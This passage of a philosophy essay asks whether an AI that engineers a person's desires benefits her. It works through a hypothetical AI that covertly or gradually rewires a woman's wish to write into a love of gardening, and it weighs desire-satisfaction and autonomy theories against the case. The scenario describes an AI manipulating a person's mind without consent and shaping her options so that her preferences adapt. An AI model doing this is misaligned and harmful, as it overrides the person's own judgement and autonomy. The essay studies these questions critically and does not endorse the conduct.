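Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Have we done her a favour? Kate may never find out about the paint, so pleasure can't be the reason for saying that we have. Parfit would exclude her wish because it isn't about her own life. To meet that objection, we can suppose that Kate was born on a Thursday and that the pill instead makes her wish fervently that she had been.

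Fehige's answer is no. He calls his view antifrustrationism, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes its central claim: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." A frustrated preference is bad, and a satisfied one is no better than no preference at all. Peter Singer has compared this way of thinking to a ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit. The last column of the table works this way, so the ninety easy desires do not change it.

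The ledger also fits what we would say about people who help Mara later. Suppose blight threatens the roses and a neighbour saves them. The neighbour has surely done her a good turn, even if the AI did her none by making her care about roses. Some philosophers want to keep both judgments without Fehige's pessimism. Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have, but that there is nothing good about giving them extra wants they can satisfy. It is hard to say, though, when a want becomes one that a person "actually has". If saving the roses benefits Mara once she loves them, then the life with the operation and the roses contains a benefit that the life without them lacks, and we are close to saying that the operation benefited her. Fehige avoids this because on his view saving the roses only prevents a loss.

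The main objection to Fehige is that if satisfied preferences add nothing, a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person than never having existed, and a wonderful life with one small frustration is worse. Fehige accepts this, but few others want to. The view also has trouble explaining why someone who introduces a friend to a dish or a hobby that the friend comes to love seems to have given them something. It has similar trouble with a heartbroken young man who wants nothing from the future but still has a good deal to lose by dying, because of what he would come to want.

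Another problem for Mara is that Fehige's view doesn't rule out deleting desires. Removing her six frustrated desires takes her from −6 to 0, exactly as satisfying them would, and nothing can improve her position after that. The AI would have done just as well by removing all ten. The view does give her one protection that a summative theory lacks. If she strongly wants nobody to interfere with her desires, the AI can't make up for overriding that want by giving her new pleasures, though it could follow Zinke's advice and remove the want first.

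### The fox and the grapes

In every case so far, an agent has produced the desire on purpose. An adaptive preference, such as the one that led Underhill's daughter to give up the violin, is a response to the available options and can form without such an agent. The usual example is a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to question whether satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice and social choice. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian will find no loss of welfare, since the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster concludes that it is difficult to justify denying him the grapes by citing his preferences. Similarly, a landlord who locks the garden gate until the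 tenants stop asking for access can't justify keeping it locked by saying they don't want the garden.

The fable leaves it unclear whether the fox came to believe, falsely, that these grapes taste bad or stopped liking grapes. In La Fontaine's version, the grapes look ripe and he calls them too green, which suggests a false belief. In an English version, he insists to this day that he doesn't care for grapes, which suggests a change of taste. An informed-desire theory can deal with the false belief, because a fox who learned that the grapes were sweet would want them again. It doesn't help with a real change of taste, or with Mara's case after the AI has altered her motivation.

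La Fontaine sides with the fox. The fable ends by asking whether he didn't do better than complain, and Elster prints the question at the head of the chapter. He also prints the prayer from Alcoholics Anonymous that asks for the serenity to accept what one can't change, and the fox does seem to have some serenity. But the prayer is for people who know what they are accepting and why, while on Elster's account the fox's change of heart simply happens to him. (Planning one's own character on purpose is a different thing.)

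An AI that controlled someone's options could produce such changes deliberately, without a precise method for altering motives. It could put what Mara wants slightly out of reach and wait for her preferences to adapt. The resulting preference would be both adaptive and engineered.

### Deprived people

The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. People who have long been poor or dominated, such as a beggar without hope or a housewife whose husband rules her, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no chance of getting. They can then look fairly well off if we measure well-being by desire satisfaction. Sen liked to cite a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers near Calcutta described their health as poor or indifferent, while only 2.5% of the widows did. Given how widows lived in Bengal at that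 time, it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. Sen concluded that we should judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, not by how satisfied they feel.

The survey concerns how people judged their health, which isn't quite the same as what they wanted. Martha Nussbaum's examples are closer to desires. In *Women and Human Development*, she describes badly malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it, because they knew no other way of living. Later they demanded water and electricity from local officials. Nussbaum argues that if all existing preferences count equally in politics, nobody can radically criticise the institutions that produced those preferences.

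A desire theorist can reply that people who have stopped complaining may not have stopped wanting. It is hard to believe that those women preferred dirty water to clean. They had no clean water to choose, and when they saw that they might get some, they asked for it. If so, the desire theory can explain that they were badly off because they weren't getting something they would have preferred. Even someone who really has acquired a taste for a poor diet usually does better eating what they like than going without it. This reply seems right about many of the cases in the literature, but it depends on the women having a preference for clean water that could be revived, so it wouldn't work for a preference that an AI had removed completely.

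Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that deprivation can distort what people want, but warns outsiders against seeing this wherever people live differently from themselves. Suppose a woman always eats after everyone else in her household. She may think she deserves less food. She may also know she is hungry and accept it to keep the goodwill of the relatives who house her, in which case the arrangement needs to change rather than her thinking. Or she may be following a custom that does her no harm. Khader therefore criticizes only preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, and that the person formed in bad conditions and would probably give up in better ones.

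The warning matters more when whoever diagnoses the preference can also change it. An AI that mistook nuns' contentment with convent life for a symptom of deprivation would seem to have a humane reason to engineer their desires. Khader's test makes this mistake less likely, but it depends on an account of flourishing, so anyone who adopts it is no longer judging benefit by desires alone.

### In defence of adapting

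Almost everyone has preferences shaped by the options available to them. A boy who isn't good enough to play professional football comes to care about coaching, and at forty he may be unable to imagine anything he would rather do. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that other philosophers have been too quick to dismiss them as sour grapes. Our preferences generally give us some reason to act, and Bruckner sees no grounds for making an exception whenever a preference has adjusted to what is feasible. He separates the good cases from the bad by the person's own appraisal. The coach's preference passes if he thinks about how he came to love coaching and is glad of it, but it may not pass if the thought troubles him.

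Bruckner grants that not all reflection is good enough, since people can approve of their own confused thinking, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He also resists the idea that someone with talent for more has wasted their life by aiming very low to avoid frustration. Readers who pity such a person are probably relying on a standard that the person doesn't share.

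Like the coach, Mara looks back and approves. But the coach tried, failed, sulked for a year and found something else, and nobody rewrote his judgement to make him approve. Bruckner's test gives us a reason to leave people like him alone, but it is much less informative about someone whose approval may have come with the desire.

Dale Dorsey thinks the category of adaptive preferences is a red herring, because the fact that a preference is an adaptation doesn't explain why it would deserve no weight. When an adaptive preference seems to deserve none, the reason may be that the person is badly misinformed, that the preference conflicts with what they value most, or that its object is bad for them. Each of these faults would matter just as much if the preference had formed in some other way, and many adaptive preferences have none of them.

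Dorsey is persuasive about well-being. A malnourished woman is badly off because she is malnourished, and it hardly matters whether she is used to it. Other philosophers do fault how the preference arose, as Ben Colburn does when he blames covert influence, but their objection tends to be about autonomy. Elster's point about justification also holds. Someone who kept the fox from the grapes can't justify it by the fox's indifference to them, even if the fox is no worse off. Similarly, an AI can't justify removing Mara's wish by pointing out that she no longer has it.

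### Who can call the garden a good life

Heathwood discusses a case very close to Mara's. An eccentric billionaire offers you a Brand-New Life, with a city that doesn't appeal to you, friends you don't want to know and a career that doesn't interest you. You will never see your present friends or family again, but you will take a complacency pill that gradually makes you want all of this and lets your longing for the old life fade. Heathwood accepts the conclusion most people want to avoid, that you would be better off taking the offer because your new desires will be so much better satisfied than your old ones.

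He says he wouldn't contemplate accepting it himself, and he doesn't think refusing is irrational. So an actual-desire theorist who calls the garden good for Mara has to accept that a person can sensibly turn down the better life, and probably also that Zinke's machine would make her life better still. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* draws the opposite conclusion about a similar pill, which makes an already happy person happier by replacing their goals and loved ones. Taking the pill could be worse for someone who prefers not to, out of loyalty to what they care about now.

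If we tried to avoid Heathwood's conclusion by judging every possible life by the desires you actually have, then, as Heathwood points out, the new life would be the better one if you accepted it and the worse one if you turned it down. You would also never have reason to try an unfamiliar cuisine that you would love.

Parfit's global theory reliably rules out engineered contentment only if the AI can't change a person's preferences about their life as a whole. The theory gives the right answer about the addict because the man with the syringe didn't change the addict's wish not to be an addict. But Parfit judges each alternative by the preferences you would have in it. If the AI also changes Mara's view of what sort of life she wants as a whole, she will globally prefer the garden once she is in it, and the theory can count the garden as her best life.

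A desire theorist who thinks the garden is a loss could also count people's past desires about their own lives. Parfit describes an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and will never learn that his children's lives have gone badly, partly through his own mistakes. If that makes his life worse, and would do so even if it happened after his death, then Mara's years of wanting to write a good novel might count against the garden. But the exile never stopped wanting to be a good parent, while Mara has stopped wanting to write. If her old wish still counts, Forrester's objection about the desires we had as children applies again.

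On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and his examples of possible bad things include being manipulated and being deprived of liberty. By such a list, what the AI did was bad for Mara even if she never minds. But anyone who says so has to tell a contented woman that something is wrong with her life by a standard she rejects, which was Mond's complaint about John. And if writing made her wretched and lonely, and she now has friends and an absorbing occupation, those gains could outweigh the harm of being manipulated.

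Parfit also considers combining the two approaches, so that what is good for someone is to be engaged in something worthwhile and to want to be. Gardening is worthwhile and Mara wants to do it, so her life may go rather well on this view, and much better than a life devoted to the colour of a kettle. Defenders of this view must accept that an AI could give people good lives by engineering their desires, provided that the desires were for worthwhile things.

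Satisfying an engineered desire is less likely to count as a benefit under L. W. Sumner's theory, which identifies well-being with authentic happiness. Authentic happiness requires that a person's satisfaction with their life be both informed and autonomous. If Mara's satisfaction isn't autonomous, it doesn't show that her life is going well. Sumner then has to explain why a woman who learned to love gardening from her mother is autonomously satisfied and Mara is not.

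## What makes a desire a person's own

The AI gave Mara a love of gardening overnight, and she is as pleased with it as other gardeners are with theirs. A critic who says this desire isn't really hers needs a theory of what would have made it hers. On some theories, whether a desire is hers depends only on her present state of mind, while on others it also depends on how the desire arose, or on her relations with the people and facts around her.

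### Approving of one's own desires

The best-known theory comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*). Wanting to write a novel is a first-order desire. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to exercise. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act their will, and someone who wants a certain desire to be their will has a second-order volition. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know what a craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but doesn't want that desire to lead to taking it.

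Frankfurt explains ownership with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it, because he has sided with the desire that lost. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire should win, much like an animal or a small child. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, since he would take the drug whether or not he approved of wanting it. But Frankfurt thinks he has made this will his own by approving of it, and that he takes the drug of his own free will.

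Gerald Dworkin's theory is similar. As Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Dworkin defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. Dworkin adds a condition of "procedural independence", which means that nobody has subverted the reflection, for instance by hypnosis or subliminal messages. He admits that he has no general account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it.

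### Values and mere desires

In his own essay in the same volume, "Free Agency" (1975), Watson objects that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Adding it to an inner conflict doesn't explain why any of the competing desires should count as the person's own. Somebody could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to first-order ones, and appealing to third-order desires would only repeat the problem. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask at any higher level. Watson replies that this either ends the regress arbitrarily or shows that commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, is what makes a desire the person's own. He adds that people usually commit themselves to courses of action, not to desires.

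Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath yet see no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles they would say define a good life, if asked in a cool moment and not deceiving themselves. They act freely to the extent that these values determine what they do. A person can reject some of their values on the basis of others, but can't reject all of them at once, because they would have no standpoint left from which to judge them. Moral feelings don't always count as values. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it long after they stop seeing any reason to stay married.

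Suppose the AI gave Mara a strong urge to garden and changed nothing else. She would still think the novel more worth her time, and she would be annoyed to keep finding herself gardening. Frankfurt and Watson could both explain why this urge isn't her own.

### Engineering the approval

A more capable AI would also make Mara glad to be a gardener and lower her opinion of novels. She would then approve of her new desire, and it would match her values, so it would be hers on both theories. On these theories, the desire fails to be hers only if the AI leaves in place attitudes that conflict with it. It is hard to believe that tampering with someone's mind stops threatening her autonomy when the tampering is more thorough.

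In the introduction to the 1982 volume, Watson accepts much of this. Watson writes that Frankfurt's distinctions deal well with compulsive desires, but not with the question of where second-order attitudes come from. Watson asks whether the citizens of Huxley's World State might have effective second-order volitions, and concedes in a footnote that the same problem affects "Free Agency".

An ordinary upbringing can raise the same problem. Colburn retells Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who was raised to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. An endorsement theory implies that she should side with obedience, even though her wish not to wash the dishes may be the only desire here that nobody trained into her. Similarly, if the AI found Mara's opinions easier to alter than her wishes, it might leave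 her with a stray longing to write and a firm conviction that the longing is childish. On Frankfurt's theory, the conviction would then count as her own and the longing as alien to her.

Frankfurt thinks it is coherent to suppose that another agent brought about a person's free will. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says that the addict and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for its going on. By the same reasoning, the AI could be to blame for what it did to Mara even though her love of the garden is her own. A critic who accepts this has to give up premise (2) of the argument against engineered preferences, that a desire produced in this way is not the person's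 own.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele uses the example of Ann and Beth to argue that Frankfurt is wrong about what makes a desire a person's own. After the dean's treatment, Beth has the same desires and values as Ann, and she regards her own desires the same way Ann regards hers.

1. Ann and Beth are now psychologically exactly alike.
2. If a person's present psychology settled which of their desires were their own, Ann and Beth would be alike in this respect too.
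3. Ann's devotion to work is her own, and Beth's isn't.

So a person's present psychology doesn't settle the matter. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, accepts this conclusion and describes two ways of resisting it. Frankfurt seems to deny that the twins differ in this respect. David Shoemaker suggests that every victim of mind control must lack the ability to examine the implanted attitudes and change them. Weimer replies that a brainwasher could leave this ability intact and make the new values so central to the victim's identity that she judges everything else by them and seldom thinks of judging them. If Beth wonders whether to take Sundays off, she will consider whether it would be good for her work. Ann does the same, so this can't be the difference between them.

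The argument depends on the intuition that Beth's devotion isn't hers. Sripada reports in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that people on both sides of the free will debate mostly agree that a brainwashed person is unfree but disagree about why. Some think we are responding to the victim's lack of ultimate control over what she does, and others think we are responding to damage to her mind and will. Mele's story rules out such damage, but readers who hear that the dean has had Beth brainwashed may well imagine it anyway, and to that extent the intuition is weaker evidence than it seems.

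### What the person would say about the desire's history

If Ann and Beth do differ, it must be in how they came to be as they are. John Christman first proposed in 1991 that a desire is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and this approval wasn't due to irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. By this standard, Mara's love of gardening isn't autonomous, because she would have protested on the night the AI rewired her.

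The test is less reliable if the AI takes two years. In the spring, it only arranges some pleasant evenings outdoors, and Mara, who still thinks of herself as a novelist, does not object. By the autumn she cares a little less about the book. The AI's next step would have alarmed her in the spring, but it seems harmless by her current standards. She could approve of every step, each time using standards that the earlier steps had loosened.

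Christman later changed the test. As Garnett (2011) describes it in *Taking the self out of self-rule*, an attitude is autonomous if the person would feel no need to repudiate it or resist its effects when reflecting critically on it in light of how it arose. This test is easier to meet than one that requires approval, and it avoids an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people don't fully approve of many of their perfectly authentic traits. For example, a man can be ashamed of how competitive he is and still regard the competitiveness as his own.

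But Weimer points out that a person's reaction to the history depends on their present psychology, so the problem of the twins comes back. If we told Beth everything, she would judge it by the values she now has and might be grateful to the dean for making her so productive. Mara could likewise read a complete log of what the AI did to her and think the AI had been considerate.

Defenders of historical accounts usually reply that the reflection must be free of distorting influences. That seems right, but they need to say which influences distort. If Mara's new standards distort her reflection because the AI implanted them, we have already assumed that implanted attitudes are not a person's own, and asking for her reaction adds nothing. If only things like drugs, exhaustion and muddled thinking count as distortions, a well-made implant will count as her own.

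Garnett finds another gap in Christman's test, using Mele's example of an investor called Connie. An investment firm gives Connie invented figures. She reasons from them faultlessly and chooses the policy that earns the firm the most at her expense. When a desire comes from new information, the test requires only that the reasoning be consistent, so Connie passes. Extending the test to cover false beliefs would go too far, because it would also deny autonomy to someone who made the same mistake from an out-of-date brochure. If an AI gave Mara forged facts and left all the reasoning to her, her resulting desire could pass the test in the same way.

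### Bypassing the person's judgement

Mele's own test doesn't depend on the person's opinion. According to Weimer's summary, an attitude is compelled, and so not autonomous, if it meets four conditions.

1. The person acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise their values.
2. Because of this, they are practically unable to get rid of it.
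3. They didn't arrange the bypassing themselves.
4. They don't have, and never had, other attitudes that would support their identifying with it. (Attitudes don't count if they are themselves the result of unrequested bypassing and the person can't get rid of them.)

The exception in brackets deals with an AI that also shapes the standards a person uses in reflection. Mara's new values support her love of the garden, but the same operation produced both, so the values can't justify that operation. Because the test doesn't depend on her verdict, it is much harder to corrupt than Christman's. To apply this test to herself, she would need a reliable record of what the AI had done.

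This test also has gaps. Most people have had some passing interest in most harmless pursuits. If Mara once enjoyed keeping a window box for a summer, she may already have had an attitude that supports identifying with gardening, so an AI could evade the test by choosing new desires from her old enthusiasms. It could also make the new desire just weak enough that she could get rid of it. Slow conditioning is even harder to classify, because Mara notices things and makes choices throughout. It isn't clear whether the AI has bypassed her judgement or only controlled what reached it.

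A defender can point out that Mele offers these conditions only as sufficient for a desire to be compelled. A desire that doesn't meet them may still fail to be the person's own for some other reason. Weimer gives one, using Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who carefully decides to become a heroin addict for research. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but finds that she can't stop, so her craving is no longer autonomous, even though it began that way.

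Weimer requires that a person be able to recognise when new evidence calls for reconsidering an attitude, to reconsider it rationally, and to give it up if that seems best. This doesn't mean people must be able to drop any value at will. Luther couldn't abandon his convictions at the Diet of Worms, and we don't usually think this made them less his own. But suppose that the evening before, someone had shown him reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had recently added the biblical passages he relied on. If he couldn't take this in, or couldn't change his views accordingly, we might doubt that he was in control of them.

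### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn's test looks better suited to the slow conditioning of Mara. For Colburn, autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself requires endorsement and independence. The endorsement can be implicit. A talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research may never have weighed the two careers, but she endorses her choice if she would stand by it on reflection. Her commitments aren't independent if they have a covert explanation, one that is hidden from her and would no longer explain them if it weren't hidden.

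Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp: a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and in the interval people queue up and sincerely say they fancy some. The adverts explain why they want it, but nobody who sincerely wants the ice cream thinks the adverts are their only reason. If the manager told them the truth, some would find other reasons for wanting it, and the adverts would no longer be the full explanation. Others would disown the desire and be left with an unwanted craving. Colburn explains the fox's low opinion of the grapes in the same way, since the fox can't keep believing they are sour if he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them.

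An influence on a desire is covert only if it has to stay hidden from the person to work. If being unnoticed were enough, ordinary hunger would threaten people's autonomy, because few people know what produces it. Warm lighting and well-timed compliments are covert if they draw Mara into the garden only as long as she thinks they are accidental. Colburn applies the test to values and higher-order preferences as well as to ordinary desires, so these also fail it if the AI has covertly shaped them.

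Suppose instead that the AI works openly. At breakfast it tells Mara that during the night it removed her wish to write and gave her a love of gardens, and it shows her the record. She reads it without concern and goes out to the roses. When a friend asks why she likes them so much, she says that the AI made her like them. Colburn expects people who learn the truth either to find reasons of their own or to disown the desire, but Mara does neither. The influence isn't covert, because nothing is hidden from her and the AI's action still explains her desire.

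This is a serious limitation. The cinema's trick is weak enough that disclosure can disrupt it, but the effects of the AI's rewiring survive full disclosure. The test may not even catch the rewiring when it is done secretly. If Mara's love of roses would have survived her being told, the AI hid the explanation only for convenience and didn't need to.

Colburn could reply that as long as Mara doesn't know about the rewiring, her own explanation (that roses are lovely) plays no part in the true one. Colburn finds the same fault in brainwashing someone into a cult, and it is a good reason to count the secret rewiring as covert. For the open version, Colburn could point out that the absence of covert influence is offered only as a necessary condition of independence, so other things might undermine independence too. But then the theory needs another condition, and Mele's condition about bypassing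 the person's judgement is an obvious one to borrow.

### Social standing and real reasons

Other philosophers think approval and history are not enough to make a desire a person's own. A standard example is Thomas Hill's deferential wife, whom Knutzen (2020) discusses in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and tends not to form interests of her own. Nobody forces her to live like this, and she is proud of it. She can be autonomous on Dworkin's theory.

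Among substantive and relational accounts of autonomy, some restrict the content of autonomous preferences, so that a wish to be subservient can't qualify. Paul Benson requires a sense of self-worth, meaning that a person must trust their own ability to make decisions. Marina Oshana and others require a certain social position, so that someone who lives under another's command isn't autonomous, even if they freely chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main objection, that such requirements reserve autonomy for ways of life the theorist happens to approve of. They would seem to exclude a woman who enters a strict convent after years of careful thought. One reply is to build in only values that all reasonable people could accept.

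Restrictions on the content of desires don't rule out Mara's love of roses, because it isn't subservient. A requirement of self-worth doesn't rule it out either, because an AI that can make her love gardening can presumably make her confident too. Her social position is harder to fake, because an AI that can rewrite her motives overnight has power over her whatever she thinks of it. But the AI also has this power when it persuades her honestly, so an account based on social position may imply that her autonomy is lacking even then.

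Reasons-based accounts require that a person be able to recognise and act on a wide enough range of genuine reasons. Knutzen treats this ability as central to autonomy and authenticity as secondary. The rationale given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) is that most people want to do what they have good reason to do, so if something stops them from seeing those reasons, they have in a sense not authorised what they end up doing.

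To apply this test to Mara, we would ask whether she can still respond to reasons for writing. Suppose the half-finished draft turns out to be excellent and a reader begs for the remaining chapters. If neither fact could influence her, the AI has damaged her autonomy. This holds even if the AI also shaped her standards, because the test concerns the reasons that exist, whether or not she accepts them. But if she can weigh these reasons properly and still prefers the garden, she passes, even though the AI never asked her permission.

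On this account, an AI could make a callous man more autonomous by rewiring him to notice when other people are in pain, because he would then respond to more of the reasons there are. This consequence is awkward, but a defender could say that the AI improved his capacity for self-government and still violated his right to decide about himself. Another worry is that someone has to decide which reasons are genuine, and may then impose them on everyone else. Knutzen argues that such theories, properly understood, needn't conflict with liberal commitments.

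### Four versions of Mara

In each of the four cases below, Mara ends up preferring the garden. In the first two, the AI has shaped her preference so thoroughly that she approves of it, has values that match it, and wouldn't reject it if she learned what had happened. In the third, she gave up the novel after a month of thinking about honest reports from readers. In the fourth, she asked the AI to remove her wish to write, and it did. The columns stand for the theories of Frankfurt, Dworkin, Watson, Christman (the later version), Mele and Colburn, then relational accounts based on social position, and finally reasons-based accounts.

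| Mara was | Endorsement | Independent endorsement | Matching values | No rejection | No bypassing | No covert influence | Social position | Real reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly rewired | Hers | Not hers | Hers | Hers | Not hers | Probably not hers | Not hers | Depends |
| Slowly conditioned | Hers | Probably not hers | Hers | Hers | Unclear | Probably not hers | Not hers | Depends |
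| Persuaded by true reasons | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Depends | Hers |
| Changed at her own request | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Depends | Depends |

For Mele and Colburn, "hers" means only that their tests give no reason to deny that the desire is Mara's. Under "Social position", the last two rows depend on whether the AI could have overruled her if she had disagreed. Under "Real reasons", "depends" refers to whether the AI left her able to respond to the reasons for writing.

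Christman's test was supposed to take history into account, but it gives the same answers as Frankfurt's and Watson's. It considers history only through Mara's reactions to it, and in the first two rows the AI has arranged those reactions. Opinion is least settled about slow conditioning, which is also the easiest of the engineered cases to imagine. Nobody knows how to replace a person's ambitions overnight, but an AI that chose what Mara saw each day could already begin to shift hers.

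The theories agree more about the Mara who asked for the change. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that people arrange themselves. In a footnote, Colburn describes a similar case, in which someone who has failed to reform their own character turns to a master of covert techniques. This person knows about the decision to use the techniques, though the techniques themselves are hidden. These verdicts depend on the request being Mara's own, and they may not be permanent. If an editor offers to publish the draft next March and Mara can't consider the offer, then on Weimer's view her preference for the garden is no longer autonomous, even if she asked for it herself.

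### Her own desire under another's rule

Garnett doubts that ownership is the right thing to look for. He argues that the "self" in "self-rule" is only a reflexive, as in "self-adhesive", whereas most theories of autonomy assume that self-rule is rule by a person's true self. A self-adhesive envelope sticks to itself without having a self that does the sticking. On Garnett's view, a person is self-ruled if and only if no other agent rules them. Connie isn't self-ruled, because the firm controls her decision, but somebody who relies on an old brochure is mistaken without being ruled by anyone. A woman whose upbringing taught her always to put men's needs above her own may have values that are authentically hers and still lack self-rule in important respects.

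If Garnett is right, the critic of engineered preferences doesn't need premise (2). Frankfurt could be correct that Mara's love of roses is entirely hers, and the AI would still have ruled her by deciding what she would love. The critic would no longer have to deny that Mara's contentment is her own, but would have to explain when influencing someone amounts to ruling them. Garnett relies mainly on clear examples to draw that line. Victims of coercion, members of psychologically oppressive cults and most of the characters in *Brave New World* are subject to the rule of others, while people who change their minds because of a better argument are not. Mara, who was conditioned slowly, is hard to place in either group.

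## Engineering, upbringing and manipulation

Mara never chose to want to be a novelist. Her father read to her every night, a teacher praised one of her stories, and one wet summer she had a library card and little else to do. If her love of gardening isn't her own because the AI engineered it, someone could ask why her love of writing is her own, when these influences produced it. This is the hardest objection to premise (2), which says that a desire is not a person's own if it was produced without their judgement.

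It doesn't help to reply that Mara later chose to be a writer. Garnett explains in *Freedom and Indoctrination* that any choice that isn't random draws on a motive the person already has. If she chose that motive, she did so because of an earlier one. Nobody has made infinitely many choices, so the chain ends in motives she didn't choose, which came from genes, parents, culture or accident. Perhaps Mara never had a "genuine" choice, and the AI only replaced one outside cause with another.

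### Wants that producers create

Galbraith (1958) made a version of this argument about advertising in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. He argued that we can't defend production as satisfying people's wants if it also creates those wants. He imagines a man who wakes each morning to demons that make him crave silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. We should be glad to find him these things, however odd the craving. But if he bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith also compares economists who ignore advertising to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full.

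Galbraith allows that a want with a bizarre or even immoral origin can be well worth satisfying. He objects only when someone uses the want to justify the process that created it. By the same reasoning, if an AI gives Mara ninety easy desires, satisfying them doesn't prove that the AI is useful. This is a good argument about how much credit the AI deserves, but it doesn't support premise (2), because the man's passion for silk shirts may be entirely his own.

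Galbraith also claims that wants advertising can create aren't very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that hardly anything we care about would pass this test. Our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest by seeing other people enjoy things. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, even employing writers to do it. If a want matters less because someone had to create it, most of human culture matters less, including Mara's novel.

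Hayek also denied that any producer determines what people want. Each advertiser is one influence among many, its rivals promote other products, and customers can still choose between them. Even people who heard from only one producer would soon learn more from their neighbours' example. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants. Mara's AI comes close to being such a producer. It has no competitor in her house, and if her neighbours all have the same AI, their example may not offset its influence.

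Defenders of "nudging" also argue that outside influence is inevitable. A nudge changes what people do without changing their options, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people always choose within some arrangement of options, so objecting to nudges in general is pointless. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, compares this to arguing that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities. Many old cities grew gradually without a planner. Similarly, something was bound to shape Mara's wants, but that doesn't mean anyone had to design them.

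Koralus's reply answers the case of the weather but not that of Mara's father, who read to her partly because he hoped she would love books. If deliberate influence were enough to make a desire alien, good parents would give their children many alien desires.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

The same difficulty appears in the debate about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the remote past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Compatibilists think people could be free and morally responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues for incompatibilism with four cases, which McKenna (2014) summarises in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons.

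1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control his brain by something like radio. They produce his every state from moment to moment, including the reasoning that leads to the killing.
2. The neuroscientists can't control Plum directly, but they programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. In his circumstances, this makes the killing inevitable.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in the same way, when he was too young to prevent it.
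4. Plum had a normal upbringing, in a universe where determinism is true.

Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for freedom in all four cases. No irresistible desire drives him, he acts in character, and he approves of the desire he acts on. He also responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and he can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any relevant way. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody is responsible if determinism is true.

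Some critics objected that moment-by-moment control leaves Plum with no agency. De Marco and Cyr (2024) quote a later version of the case in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In that version, the neuroscientists only press a button just before Plum starts to think, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to lead to murder. This version is closer to what the AI did to Mara, who does her own thinking once the AI has finished.

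In Alfred Mele's zygote case, which involves no button, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the universe and its laws to build a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. In Mele's description, which Fischer quotes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, the adult Ernie is mentally healthy, ideally self-controlled and good at deliberating. Diana did all her work before he was born, and nobody has tampered with his mind since, but many people are still reluctant to call him free.

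These cases are mainly about responsibility for actions, while premise (2) is about ownership of desires. But they raise the same problem for the critic of engineered preferences. If engineering does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary causes, then either Mara's wish to write was never hers, or her love of gardening is hers too.

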